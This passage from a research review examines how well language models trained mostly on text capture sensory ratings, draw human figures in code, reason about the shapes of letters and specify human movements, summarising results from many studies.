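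Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal representation of a sensory adjective was closer to a synonym than to an opposite. Text-only BERT did best, with 72 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A typical mistake was to place "dry" closer to "wet" than to "waterless". Opposites appear in similar sentences, so a model that learns from context can easily represent them as similar in meaning. The vision-language models did no better overall than their text-only counterparts.

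### What larger text-only models can rate

Text-only models can get much better at sensory ratings as they grow, which counts against the idea that missing senses set a firm limit. Chlapanis and colleagues collected ratings from 21 models, six of them text-only, with two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. On the sensory qualities, Llama 3.1's correlation with human ratings rose from −0.16 with 8 billion parameters to 0.73 with 70 billion. The multimodal Gemini 3 Flash had the best result of any model, 0.89, but text alone was enough for a strong correlation. The human ratings were averages over many people, which are easier to match than individuals' ratings, and the nouns and questions differed from those of Xu and colleagues. The earlier finding still stands for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but no longer holds for text-only models in general.

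Neither greater size nor training on pictures seems to fix models' weakness at rating movement. On self-motion, the one movement quality in the same rating task, the larger Llama did slightly worse than the smaller one (0.50 against 0.53). Several of the strongest multimodal models did worse still, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 0.39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.12. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Writers may describe movements less often (a case of reporting bias), or people's knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. The poor results of multimodal models fit both explanations, because a still picture shows very little of how a movement feels or unfolds.

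### Recovering the ratings from word vectors

Testing a chatbot has two other drawbacks, because it may have learned from images and its training text may have included the published norms. Word vectors largely avoid both problems. Chen and colleagues collected ratings of 3,000 Mandarin words from 378 people and used existing vectors for 2,859 of them, which a program had learned from Chinese web pages and news. For each sense and body part, they fitted a simple formula that predicts a word's rating from its vector. They used nine tenths of the words to fit the formula and predicted ratings for the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had a prediction for every word.

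The predicted and human ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.62, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. For "breakfast", people rated taste 4.5 on average, and the formula predicted 3.0. For "longing", people rated sensations inside the body 4.2, and the formula predicted 3.6. Representational similarity analysis of all eleven ratings at once showed a correlation of 0.54 between the predicted and human patterns.

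Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, did much the same with 34,110 English words and phrases from the Lancaster norms. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and human ratings. Small neural networks had an error of 0.016 to 0.017 with three kinds of vector, compared with 0.028 for a program that gave every word the average rating. On the original scale of 0 to 5, the typical error was about 0.6 of a point for the networks and 0.8 for the program.

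Gupta and colleagues predicted taste and smell with less error than the other senses, but taste had the lowest rank correlation in the Chinese study. The results most likely differ because most words have nothing to do with taste or smell. More than 80 per cent of the Chinese words had an average rating below 1 for these two senses. A formula that predicts a value close to zero for nearly every word will make small errors, but it will put hundreds of low-rated words in the wrong order. Neither measure alone therefore shows how well text conveys taste.

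Gupta and colleagues also tested their program on invented words, which have no published ratings. It gave "crilollering" the highest possible score for hearing. They then asked 281 students which of several invented words suited a given sense or body part. The program's scores correlated with the students' choices for six of the eleven senses and body parts, most strongly for sensations inside the body (0.73). There was no significant correlation for the foot and leg, the head, or the mouth. People evidently associate the form of a word with senses and body parts, and some of these associations are reflected in text.

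Like the probes described earlier, these formulas were fitted to human ratings to find which parts of a vector correspond to which sense. They show that text contains much of the information behind the norms, but they don't show that a language model would use it when asked for a rating.

### When a model's answers miss what it contains

A different prompt can bring out more of this information. Xu and colleagues asked for each word followed by a number, which left the model no room to describe anything first. In the caption experiment by Wang and colleagues, an instruction to imagine seeing the scene brought a text-only model closer to an image-trained one and moved it away from a sound-trained one. An instruction to imagine hearing the scene did the reverse. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without an instruction, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's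 nearest neighbours in its representations included a Sri Lankan lizard. When told to imagine seeing the scene, it wrote about fried rice and omelette, and the nearest neighbours were other foods.

The instruction only worked when the model went on to generate text. Without that step, it made the model's representations less like those of the image-trained model. Adding ten random visual words to each caption also reduced the resemblance, so the visual details had to fit what the caption described. The researchers tested captions, not word ratings, so it is still unknown whether writing a paragraph of imagined smells and tastes would have improved GPT-3.5's ratings.

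Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar gap inside two Gemma 3 models, which are multimodal. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that split a model's activity into many separate features, and looked for features that rose and fell with human ratings. The smaller model's own sensory ratings had a correlation of −0.09 with people's, yet the researchers found features that tracked every quality, including the sensory ones. For most qualities, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. These correlations are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of many features and some will fit by chance. But when they artificially strengthened the chosen features, the model's output included more properties of the matching kind. For example, strengthening the sensory feature raised the share of sensory and movement properties by 5 percentage points.

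### What comes to mind without a prompt for the senses

In a rating task, the model is told which sense to consider. A person who asks a chatbot about grief or adventure does not usually name any senses, so what the model mentions unprompted also matters. To test this, Chlapanis and colleagues asked their 21 models for four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. A Gemini model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and associations with other words. For each category, the researchers calculated the share of answers to each noun that fell into it, correlated people's shares with the model's, and then averaged the four correlations.

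Text-only Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average, about 0.37, closely followed by text-only Qwen3 8B. The estimated figure between two groups of people was 0.97. The much stronger multimodal models did worse, with 0.30 for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different nouns.

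Some of the gap might come from the method, because people in the original study listed properties for German words while the models received English translations. But a second experiment with 236 other abstract words and different categories gave a similar result, with a best model score of 0.36 against about 0.91 for people. Using Gemini to sort the answers also made little difference, since the correlation changed by only 0.014 on average when people sorted three models' answers instead. The models also scored only 0.29 to 0.53 on concrete words, where groups of people agreed at above 0.9, although Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract words.

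They conclude that more text-based training will probably not close the gap, and they attribute the models' reliance on word associations to next-word prediction. They may be right, but fine-tuning could also be the cause, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Developers fine-tune chatbots to give informative answers, which may lead them to define a word when people would recall a moment in their own lives. The result is therefore better evidence of how current models answer than of what text can teach. It also provides no evidence that images help, since text-only models ranked first and second.

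### What a rating leaves out

Fine-tuning on words and numbers alone can bring a model's ratings much closer to people's. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on other words. The similarity between its overall pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on English words, even in its ratings for body parts, where the similarity rose from 0.11 to 0.35. Much of the original model's shortfall probably came from not knowing how raters use the scale, so a near-human score after such training is weak evidence about whether a model encodes what a sensation is like.

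The norms record only how strongly a sense or body part is involved, so a rating of 5 for smell doesn't distinguish a rose from a drain. For the test word "shouter", the original model gave fairly flat ratings, while the fine-tuned one correctly gave high ratings to hearing and the mouth. Neither set of ratings shows that shouting leaves the throat sore, reddens the face and makes the veins in the neck stand out. The norms are also averages over large groups, so they can't represent how a word such as "stairs" differs for someone who uses a wheelchair.

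The ratings for the body are especially coarse. In Chen and colleagues' norms, ratings for the leg and the torso correlated at 0.87, and only 95 of the 3,000 words had a body part as their strongest feature. A model could therefore predict the torso ratings well by estimating how much movement a word involves in general, much as T5 seems to have estimated size partly from weight. It could also match every rating for the hand and arm without encoding how long an arm is, where it joins the body or which way the elbow bends.

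## Drawing a person in code

A drawing needs the facts about the body that ratings leave out. A program that draws a boxer, for instance, must contain numbers for the arm's length and the shoulder's height. A text-only model can write such a program in a drawing language, and ordinary software then turns the program into a picture, which the model does not receive. Common drawing languages are SVG, the vector format used on web pages, and TikZ, which scientists use for diagrams in papers. General programming languages such as JavaScript also work.

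*Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) uses an SVG face made of four shapes. The head is a yellow circle of radius 45 centred at (50, 50), the eyes are black circles of radius 5 at (35, 40) and (65, 40), and the mouth is a curve from (30, 60) to (70, 60) that dips in the middle. In SVG the second coordinate increases downwards, so the eyes at 40 are above the mouth at 60. A model that has never processed a picture could write this if it has learned that the eyes are level with each other, above the mouth and inside the outline of the head. It could also copy the code from its training data, since SVG smileys are common on the web.

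### From a written rule to coordinates

Drawing manuals contain rules of proportion that a model can turn into numbers. One rule is that an adult is about 7.5 heads tall. In a figure 180 units high, the head is 180 / 7.5 = 24 units high, which leaves 156 units for everything below the chin. The table lists three other traditional rules, with heights measured down from the top of the head.

| Written rule | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
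|---|---|---|
| An adult is about 7.5 heads tall | Head from 0 to 24 | Width of the head, shape of the jaw |
| The eyes are halfway down the head | Eyes at 12 | Their size and the distance between them |
| The legs are about half the height | Legs from 90 to 180 | Position of the knees, thickness of the legs |
| The arm span about equals the height | 180 from fingertip to fingertip | Length of each arm, until the shoulder width is known |

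Combining the rules can also yield facts that aren't in any single rule. If the shoulders are 40 units wide, each arm is (180 − 40) / 2 = 70 units long. With the shoulders at a height of 32, a hanging arm ends at 102, a little below the top of the legs, which is about right for an adult. A model that combines rules in this way would be inferring appearance, much as blind participants did when they wrongly inferred that a hippo has fur.

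The result is a mannequin that faces forward with its arms at its sides. Any other pose takes more geometry. Suppose the right-hand shoulder is at (110, 32) and the elbow is 35 units below it, at (110, 67). To make the figure wave, with the forearm pointing up and outwards at 45 degrees, the program has to put the fingertips at (110 + 35 cos 45°, 67 − 35 sin 45°), or about (135, 42). If the model puts them at (150, 30) instead, the forearm grows from 35 units to 54, and nothing in SVG prevents it. Software that poses a ready-made body avoids this error because its designers have already fixed the lengths of the limbs. The rules also don't help with the outline of an ear or the way a cheek folds in a smile, which few writers have described in numbers.

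### A person made of letters

The best-known early demonstration is in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft, who had access to GPT-4 before its release. They asked the model for TikZ code that would draw a person out of letters, with an O for the face, a Y for the arms and torso, and the legs of an H for the legs. They then told it in words that the torso was too long, the arms were too short, and the head seemed to rest on one arm instead of above the torso. GPT-4 corrected the figure and later added clothes on request.

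Few people have probably ever written code to draw a person out of letters, so the demonstration is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 only copied drawings from its training data. It is weaker evidence that the model knew what a body looks like, because the prompt had already assigned each letter to a body part, and the researchers, who could see the picture, named each fault. It was also a single example that nobody scored.

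Bubeck and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as not multimodal and trained on text alone. As the earlier studies showed, researchers disagree about whether later versions learned from images, and even a version that doesn't accept images may have been trained on them. GPT-3.5 therefore provides safer evidence about text-only models.

### The vision check-up

*A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested drawing on a much larger scale. It used two versions of GPT-3.5, the older Davinci and the newer Turbo, and the version of GPT-4 that doesn't accept pictures. Three other models, including Llama 2, could not reliably write drawing code that ran. Each GPT model wrote programs in four languages at three levels of complexity. The simplest prompts were 1,500 arrangements of shapes, such as a cyan square above a pink rectangle. The next level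 was 1,000 common objects, and the most complex was 1,000 photograph captions, including ones describing a chef next to a counter with jars and a couple of men herding sheep down a road.

The researchers scored each drawing with CLIP, a program trained on captioned pictures to measure how well a picture fits a text. CLIP ranked all the captions at the same level by how well they fitted the drawing, and the drawing's score was the correct caption's position in that ranking, as a percentage. If "a cabin" came fourth out of 1,000 for a drawing of a cabin, the drawing scored 99.6, while a meaningless scribble would score 50 on average. Scores fell from shapes to objects to scenes, and GPT-4 did best overall. Sharma and colleagues report in their supplement that CLIP's assessments correlated at 0.82 with those of human judges, who chose between pairs of drawings.

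Concepts that included a person were among the easiest to draw, along with vehicles and outdoor scenes. But a high CLIP score doesn't require accurate anatomy. A circle on top of five lines is clearly a person, so a figure with arms that end at the waist could get nearly full marks. The list of objects also contained similar entries, such as "player" and "person standing", but ranking below five of them would lower a drawing's score by only half a point. The result shows that the figures were recognisable as people, but the study did not measure whether their proportions were right.

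The drawings were often coarse or incomplete, and the models had trouble with textures, exact shapes and how surfaces touch. Trouble with contact especially affects drawings of people, who are often sitting on or holding something.

Sharma and colleagues also reversed the task, asking models to choose from five options what a piece of code depicted. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. To produce the code, the researchers asked people to draw objects and scenes within two minutes, using an interface that recorded each drawing as code. They collected new drawings because code from the web usually contains comments and names that reveal the answer.

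| Model | Objects (162 drawings) | Scenes (113 drawings) |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci | 13.6% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 21.2% |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on scenes is clearly better than guessing. With 162 drawings, chance alone would fairly often produce 23 per cent. GPT-4, which drew best, recognised almost nothing, whereas a person who can draw something can normally recognise someone else's drawing of it. The models failed mainly on drawings that showed a thing in an unusual way, which suggests that they had learned standard ways to draw things more than how to work out what a set of shapes looks like.

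### Correcting a drawing without seeing it

In the third part of the check-up, the researchers gave a model its own code, told it that the code did not represent the concept accurately and asked how it could do better. They repeated this up to 20 times. Unlike the criticism in the letter-figure test, the message did not name a fault, and the model never received the picture. GPT-3.5's drawings improved until they were nearly as good as GPT-4's. They were also better than the best of 20 separate attempts at the same concept, so the gain came from revision and not just from more tries.

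Revision did not always help. According to Sharma and colleagues, GPT-3.5 restarted its drawing of a bat every few rounds, made a reasonable drawing of a bucket worse and never managed to draw a clothespin. But drawings improved on average, which suggests that a first drawing understates what a text-only model encodes about appearance. The researchers saw a similar effect when they asked a model to describe how to draw the concept before writing the code. Writing first also helped in Wang and colleagues' caption experiment.

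### A vision system trained on the drawings

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether the drawings contained enough visual information to train an image-recognition network. They pooled about 80,000 drawings from all the models and blended them at random, six at a time, into 1.3 million images. They trained the network on these without labels, by having it learn which altered images came from the same original. They then froze the network and added a final layer, the only part trained on photographs, which learned from labelled examples to sort pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection.

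| Images used to train the network | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (random settings) | 4.4% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Drawings by the models, without GPT-4's | 33.6% |
| Drawings by all the models | 36.2% |
| Patterns from human-written graphics programs | 44.8% |
| Those patterns plus drawings by all the models | 46.0% |
| Real photographs of places | 55.6% |

A network trained on the drawings alone did far better than one trained on fractals, but worse than one trained on images from the human-written programs, probably because the drawings have little texture. Adding the drawings to those images improved the result by only 1.2 percentage points. MIT's *Understanding the visual knowledge of language models* (2024) reports that the system outperforms other sets of computer-generated images, but this is true only of the combination. Leaving out GPT-4's drawings made little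 difference, which is useful for the question of deprivation because the remaining drawings came from GPT-3.5. The experiment has little bearing on how models draw people, though, since ImageNet's categories are mostly animals and objects.

### Which training text teaches drawing

MIT's article attributes the models' visual knowledge to how people describe shapes and colours across the internet, in language and in code. It also notes that the researchers had no access to the models' training data. They could not count the SVG or TikZ drawings in it or check whether a model's figure was a copy, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

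Testing this requires training models on different texts. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) did so in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They trained 16 models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens of a single kind of text, such as code, law or writing about food. They then gave every model the same vision component and the same training on pictures, and asked it questions about images. The models could take in images by then, but they differed only in the text they had learned from first. On questions about counting, depth and spatial arrangement, the best models had started with code, mathematics or academic writing, or with text rich in visual description, such as writing about art or food.

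In the next experiment, which varied the proportions, scores kept rising until text that involves reasoning, including code, made up about 75 per cent of the total. Descriptions of the visible world were also necessary, but a small amount was enough, and the best mixture had about 60 per cent reasoning and 15 per cent description. The effects were modest, with average scores across the 30 mixtures ranging only from 30.7 to 32.7. The ability to recognise what is in a picture, especially small objects, instead benefited most from varied web text and depended more on the later training with pictures.

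If the same holds for drawing, code would mainly help a model arrange parts, while knowledge of what the parts look like would come from broad reading. But Han and colleagues treated code as one category, and most code does not produce drawings, so their experiment cannot show what SVG or TikZ contributes. Their tests also were not about human bodies.

Drawing code probably matters partly because programmers label it. Models have learned to do the same. *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) includes a TikZ program by GPT-4 with a block under the comment "Draw the person". In training data, such a comment works like a picture caption, connecting a word with an arrangement of shapes. For a text-only model, enough labelled code is therefore close to illustrated text, except that the illustrations are lists of numbers.

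### Conventions of drawing and the look of people

From labelled code, a model most directly learns how people draw people. A stick figure has a circle for a head, no neck, and limbs of uniform thickness. A model that had learned only this convention would score well with CLIP, even though real people don't look like that. The convention preserves some facts about bodies, such as the number of limbs and the order of the parts from top to bottom, but omits others or gets them wrong. For example, a smiley's eyes are usually in the upper half of the circle, while real eyes are about halfway down the head.

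*VGBench* (2024), a test of vector graphics, shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of knowledge. One of its captions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describes a stylised yellow face with two large round eyes, and another describes two cartoon characters behind a desk, one in a dark suit and blue tie. These captions state much of what the drawing should contain, so a model could draw the face well by translating the caption into coordinates, with no further knowledge of faces.

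Tarng and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, the same kind of tool that Chlapanis and colleagues applied to Gemma, to look for a connection between drawings and prose inside several Claude models. One feature became active at the eyes of a face made of typed characters, at the eye circles in an SVG face, and at descriptions of eyes in several languages. They had removed all comments from the drawings, so the model had to identify the eyes from their position and context. A circle activated the feature only after an earlier shape had established the face.

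The order of the code affected which features became active, even where it made little or no difference to the picture. In a dog that a person had drawn in SVG, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature became active. When the researchers moved the nose after the eyes, a nose feature became active. In another drawing, they moved the mouth away from the eyes in the code, and the mouth feature responded most to the dog's red collar. A language model reads from beginning to end, so unlike someone looking at the finished picture, it cannot use the eyes to interpret a nose that comes before them.

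The researchers also changed the strength of individual features while the model drew. They had found these features using ordinary sentences about, for example, smiling. Suppressing the "smile" feature turned the mouth of the SVG face into a frown, with a straight mouth at intermediate strengths, and strengthening a "wrinkles" feature added wrinkles. This is better evidence than a good drawing because it shows that what the model encodes about the word can control the shape. However, the face was still the smiley, in which a frown is just a curve turned upside down. Tarng and colleagues present their results as preliminary. Because Claude models accept pictures, the study cannot show that text alone would have produced the connection between the word and the shape.

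More recent models still draw less clearly than people do. In *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing, GPT-5.6 Luna made 150 SVG drawings from 30 prompts. Their average rating for recognisability was 0.40, compared with 0.53 for drawings by people. The test isn't specific to human figures, and it rewards originality, which can make a drawing harder to recognise. Luna's SVG drawings scored slightly higher than those it made with a set of drawing tools (0.33), so writing code does not explain why its drawings were less recognisable than people's.

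### The shapes of letters

A text-only model has processed trillions of letters without seeing one, which makes letters a good test of how well text conveys visual form. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) gives an example in which a model correctly described a capital H as two vertical lines with a horizontal line between them, then said that the letter would not be symmetrical if folded along its horizontal axis. The model could not use its own description to work out a simple visual fact.

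Their main test, called H-Test, has ten tasks. In each one, the model gets up to 50 examples from two groups and has to decide which group a new example belongs to, without being told the rule. The examples in one group might contain a stray capital letter, end in "-ly", or read the same backwards. People got everything right. The text-only GPT-3.5 scored 52 per cent, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters 45 per cent and Claude 2 about 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Scores did not consistently improve with larger models, more examples, step-by-step reasoning or fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of each task. The multimodal GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored 75 and 76 per cent, but LLaVA, another model with vision, scored only 55. Lee and Lim could not explain the difference.

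Lee and Lim attribute the failures to missing senses, but most of the tasks don't require sight. A blind person who reads Braille can tell whether a sentence ends in "-ly". A more likely obstacle is that language models receive words in pieces of several letters, which hides the spelling. Lee and Lim also withheld the rules, because a model could answer a direct question from memorised facts about spelling.

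Their second test, Letter Geometry, is more relevant here. One question is what a Z looks like after a quarter turn (an N). Most models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and GPT-4o scored about 15 points higher than GPT-3.5. The test has only about 90 questions, but its results fit an odd finding from the check-up, in which every model failed to draw digits in any of the four languages. Digits may be harder to draw than people because a 4 with a misplaced stroke may not be a number, while a figure with one arm too long is still a person. Programs also usually print digits as text, so there is little code that draws them from lines.

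Newer models have overtaken people on a similar task. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, asked models and 100 people to imagine, for example, a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, attach a J below it and say what the result looks like (an umbrella). Most of the 60 items were new, so the models could not have memorised those answers. People averaged 2.85 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for GPT-5 and 3.65 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5's average fell to 2.04 with minimal reasoning, so it seems to have solved the items largely by working through them in words. Making pictures of the intermediate steps did not help the models that tried it.

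The top-scoring models were all multimodal, so their scores don't measure what a model can do after training on text alone. All the open-weight models scored below people. The text-only Qwen3 had the lowest average, 1.58, but its counterpart with vision averaged only 1.99, and McCarty and Morales found no significant difference between them. This suggests that learning from pictures is not enough to make a model good at imagining shapes.

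In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) gave models code that draws up to eight rectangles and trapeziums, one line at a time and in shuffled order, and asked them to count each kind of shape. They compared text-only Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models with versions that had further training on pictures. Both kinds did about equally badly with the code, although the versions with vision did far better when given the picture. Probes found no more visual structure in the activations of the models with vision than in those of the text-only models while they processed the code.

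Pictures may have had little to add, or the usual training may never connect them with the processing of text. To find out which, Singh and colleagues trained a copy of a Qwen model with vision to produce, from the code alone, the internal activity that the original produced from the picture. This training included no counting questions, but the copy became better at counting shapes from code, even in drawings with more shapes than it had trained on. The pictures did contain something useful for understanding the code, which the model had not learned from ordinary training on images.

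## Moving a human figure from written instructions

A moving figure needs a position for every joint at every moment, whereas a drawing needs only one set of coordinates. In *How Much Do Large Language Models Know about Human Motion?* (2025), Li, Naradowsky and colleagues tested whether five language models could supply these positions for SMPL, a standard 3D model of the human body. Posing SMPL rotates its joints without changing the length of its bones. A language model therefore can't stretch a forearm by mistake, as it could in SVG, but it can still bend the wrong joint or bend the right one too far.

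GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B were the text-only models in the study. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can accept images, but in this study they received the instructions as text and were never given the resulting animations.

### From a sentence to an animation

The researchers wrote 20 instructions, including watering a plant, swinging a golf club and looking down to check a watch on the left wrist.

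The model first wrote a plan. The prompt described the person as standing with their arms hanging, and required the model to specify for each step which body parts move, where they start and finish, how long the step takes and whether the movement is then complete. GPT-4o's plan had a single two-second step, in which the head tilts down and the eyes turn to the wrist. The left arm stays at the person's side, where the watch is hard to read. Three people rated each plan for feasibility and completeness. This one averaged 3.33 out of 5, while Claude's plan for the same instruction scored 5.

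Next, the model chose a position for each of 16 body parts from a fixed list. The elbow had four options (straight, slightly bent, bent at 90 degrees and fully bent), and the upper arm had 20. In the version of the test that generally worked best, the model answered a series of simpler questions, such as whether the elbow was straight or bent and, if bent, how far. It could revise its choice afterwards.

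A program then turned these choices into joint rotations using fixed rules, and the game engine Unity moved each joint at a steady speed from one position to the next. If a joint has the angle θ₀ at time *t*₀ and θ₁ at time *t*₁, its angle in between is

θ(*t*) = θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀)(*t* − *t*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

An elbow that bends from 0 to 90 degrees in two seconds at a constant speed is at 45 degrees after one second. A real elbow speeds up and slows down, but the researchers told the judges to ignore robotic movement, so the scores don't reflect this difference.

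Finally, five people rated each animation from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the instruction. For the watch, Claude's animation got 4 and GPT-4o's got 1. A version in which the researchers chose the positions themselves got 5.

### Good plans and poor execution

The models were much better at planning movements than at carrying them out. The table gives average scores for all 20 instructions.

| Model | Learned from | Plan (of 5) | Correct positions | Animation (of 5) |
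|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Text and images | 4.57 | 73.5% | 3.29 |
| GPT-4o | Text and images | 4.68 | 70.9% | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | Text and images | 4.67 | 68.1% | 2.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 3.50 | 67.2% | 2.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Text | 4.07 | 52.6% | 2.13 |
| Positions chosen by the researchers | – | – | – | 4.57 |

The researchers measured the accuracy of positions separately. They gave every model the same plans, which GPT-4o had written and they had corrected, and counted how many of each model's choices matched their own. A model's own bad plan therefore lowers its animation score but not its accuracy.

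High accuracy did not guarantee a good animation. In one run with the watch instruction, Claude matched the researchers on 31 of 32 positions (97 per cent), but the animation failed because the shoulder did not turn to bring the wrist in line with the face. GPT-3.5's average accuracy on this instruction was as high as Claude's (95 per cent), yet the animation from its own plan got the lowest possible rating. Most of the body does not need to move when someone checks the time, so a program that left the legs, torso and right arm alone would probably get three quarters of the positions right without encoding anything about watches.

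Errors also add up. If a movement depends on six body parts, and the model has an independent 73.5 per cent chance of placing each one correctly, it has about a 16 per cent chance (0.735⁶) of placing all six correctly. Real errors aren't independent, but this illustrates how a model can place most body parts correctly and still produce a poor movement.

The arms and legs were the main problem. The judges rated each body region as good, partially good, bad or not relevant to the movement. Excluding the irrelevant cases, they rated the head good 59 per cent of the time on average across the five models and the torso 51 per cent, but the arms only 13 to 14 per cent and the legs 17 to 26 per cent. They rated the left arm bad in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 6.5 per cent when the researchers had chosen the positions.

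The models were notably inaccurate in positioning the upper arm. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the shoulder can move in so many ways, and they found that accuracy tended to fall as the number of options rose. Chance accounts for part of that pattern, since a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time with four options and 5 per cent with 20. They also found that the models placed the lower body more accurately than the upper body, which seems to contradict the judges' low opinion of the legs. This is probably because the legs often stay still, and every motionless leg counted as a correct position, while the judges could ignore it as irrelevant.

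Accuracy also depended on how the researchers asked for positions. When GPT-3.5 received all the options for a body part at once, its accuracy fell from 67 to 22 per cent, possibly because it handles long prompts poorly. Some of the errors are therefore due more to the task's format than to a lack of knowledge about the body.

### Describing a movement and specifying it

Descriptions of movement can leave out detail because their readers have bodies. A person told to "check your watch" doesn't need instructions for the shoulder, elbow and wrist, but a specification has to set all of these joints. If the upper arm hangs down and the elbow is bent at 90 degrees, the forearm can still point forwards, across the stomach or out to the side, depending on how far the upper arm is rotated about its long axis. People rarely mention this rotation when they describe someone checking the time, and a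 similar rotation is missing from Claude's animation.

Li and colleagues give the same explanation for the lower accuracy on movements with more steps and moving parts. They suggest that people write about the core of a movement, such as raising the arms, but omit the accompanying shoulder and elbow adjustments, which is a form of reporting bias. This is plausible, but the study did not examine any training text. The researchers also suggest that accuracy fell because models lose track of spatial relations over a long sequence.

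With the fixed list of positions, the models did not have to supply joint angles. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for these, it often turned joints in the wrong direction or past the limits of human anatomy. Its timing was also crude, with nearly all steps lasting whole or half seconds. In its plan for a golf swing, the club takes a second and a half to come down and across the body, which a golfer does in a fraction of a second. For mounting a horse, it got the rough direction of the whole body's movement right but not the distances. Li and colleagues note that people rarely write about how far the body as a whole moves.

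A few movements that have detailed written instructions scored very well. Claude's kneeling Japanese bow got 5, more than the researchers' own version (4.4), and text-only Llama's karate side kick got 4, against 3.8 for theirs. Books and websites explain both movements step by step. But they also explain the golf swing, for which Claude got 1.6 and Llama 1.2, so the existence of written instructions at best partly explains the high scores. Each score also comes from only five people judging a single animation.

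Li and colleagues compared some of the animations with those of MoMask, a program trained on recordings of human movement paired with descriptions. MoMask could make the figure pick up an object near its foot, which the language models consistently failed to do. But it produced much the same bow whether asked for a formal Japanese one or a simple one, while Claude made the two different. The language models also bent the figure to roughly the right height to wipe a one-metre table, which MoMask did not. The language models seem to have learned from text what a movement is for and how it differs from similar ones, while MoMask learned more from recordings about where the limbs go.

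A movement notation can supply some of what ordinary prose omits. Labanotation, used to record dance and other movement, has symbols for the body part, direction, level and duration of each action. In *LaMoGen*, Jiang, Au and colleagues (2026) had a language model compose movements in a version of this notation that pairs each symbol with a short phrase. A request to walk five steps forward and three back becomes eight separate actions, each with its own time. The system looked up similar examples for the model to work from, so the experiment doesn't test what the model could do without them.

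This notation records only three levels (high, middle and low), so a second program, trained on recorded movement, had to add how far the limbs bend, which way the body faces and how much effort the movement takes. These details increased the information in the sequence by around 60 per cent. Jiang and colleagues divided the work this way because they believed language models can plan a movement but lack the precise timing to carry it out.

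Programs can also turn movement into text. *Encoder-Free Human Motion Understanding via Structured Motion Descriptions* (2026) presents one that uses fixed rules to write out recorded movements as joint angles, movements of body parts and the path of the whole body. After light fine-tuning, eight language models could use these texts to describe the movements and answer questions about them, without any component for processing the recordings directly. Text can therefore carry the missing details if someone writes them down. However, interpreting a list of angles is easier than producing one, and the models were fine-tuned to read these lists.

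### Movement written by newer models

In 2025, Li and colleagues chose not to have models write the animation code directly, because it rarely ran. In *3AGameFactory-Motion*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that newer models can write movement directly, though not reliably. They tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 850 tasks with 50 figures, including humans, animals, winged creatures and machines. All three models are multimodal, so the test does not directly show the effects of training without visual data.

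About half of the tasks gave exact angles, distances, times or numbers of repetitions, and a program checked the result. With an error *e* and a permitted error τ, each check gave a score of

*a* = 1 if *e* ≤ τ, otherwise max(0, 2 − *e*/τ)

If the permitted error were 10 degrees, a limb that was 15 degrees off would get 0.5, and one that was 20 degrees off would get 0. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score was 47 for Claude Opus 5.5, 18 for GPT-6 Astra and 17 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Unusable files counted as zero, so these averages reflect both inaccurate movements and technical failures.

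Unlike the tasks used by Li and colleagues, these tasks stated the angles and timings in the instructions. The models had to make a knee bend to the stated angle at the right time, but they did not need to know how far a knee normally bends. Their low scores therefore can't come only from writers leaving out angles and timings. Turning a stated angle into the right rotation of the right joint seems to be a separate difficulty.

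Zeng and colleagues got better results by giving the models less to calculate. In their system, the model sets the phases of a movement and the targets for the hands, feet or other parts, and a conventional program works out the joints in between while keeping the bones at a constant length. This raised Claude's accuracy on the numerical tasks from 47 to 51. The combined system scored 58 on human figures, but the researchers give no score for Claude without the program on those figures. In one task, a human figure had to throw a left punch, a right punch and a spinning back kick within 2.2 seconds. Claude alone produced unnatural poses in which parts of the body passed through each other, but with the program, the figure performed all three moves in order.

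### Whether learning from images helps

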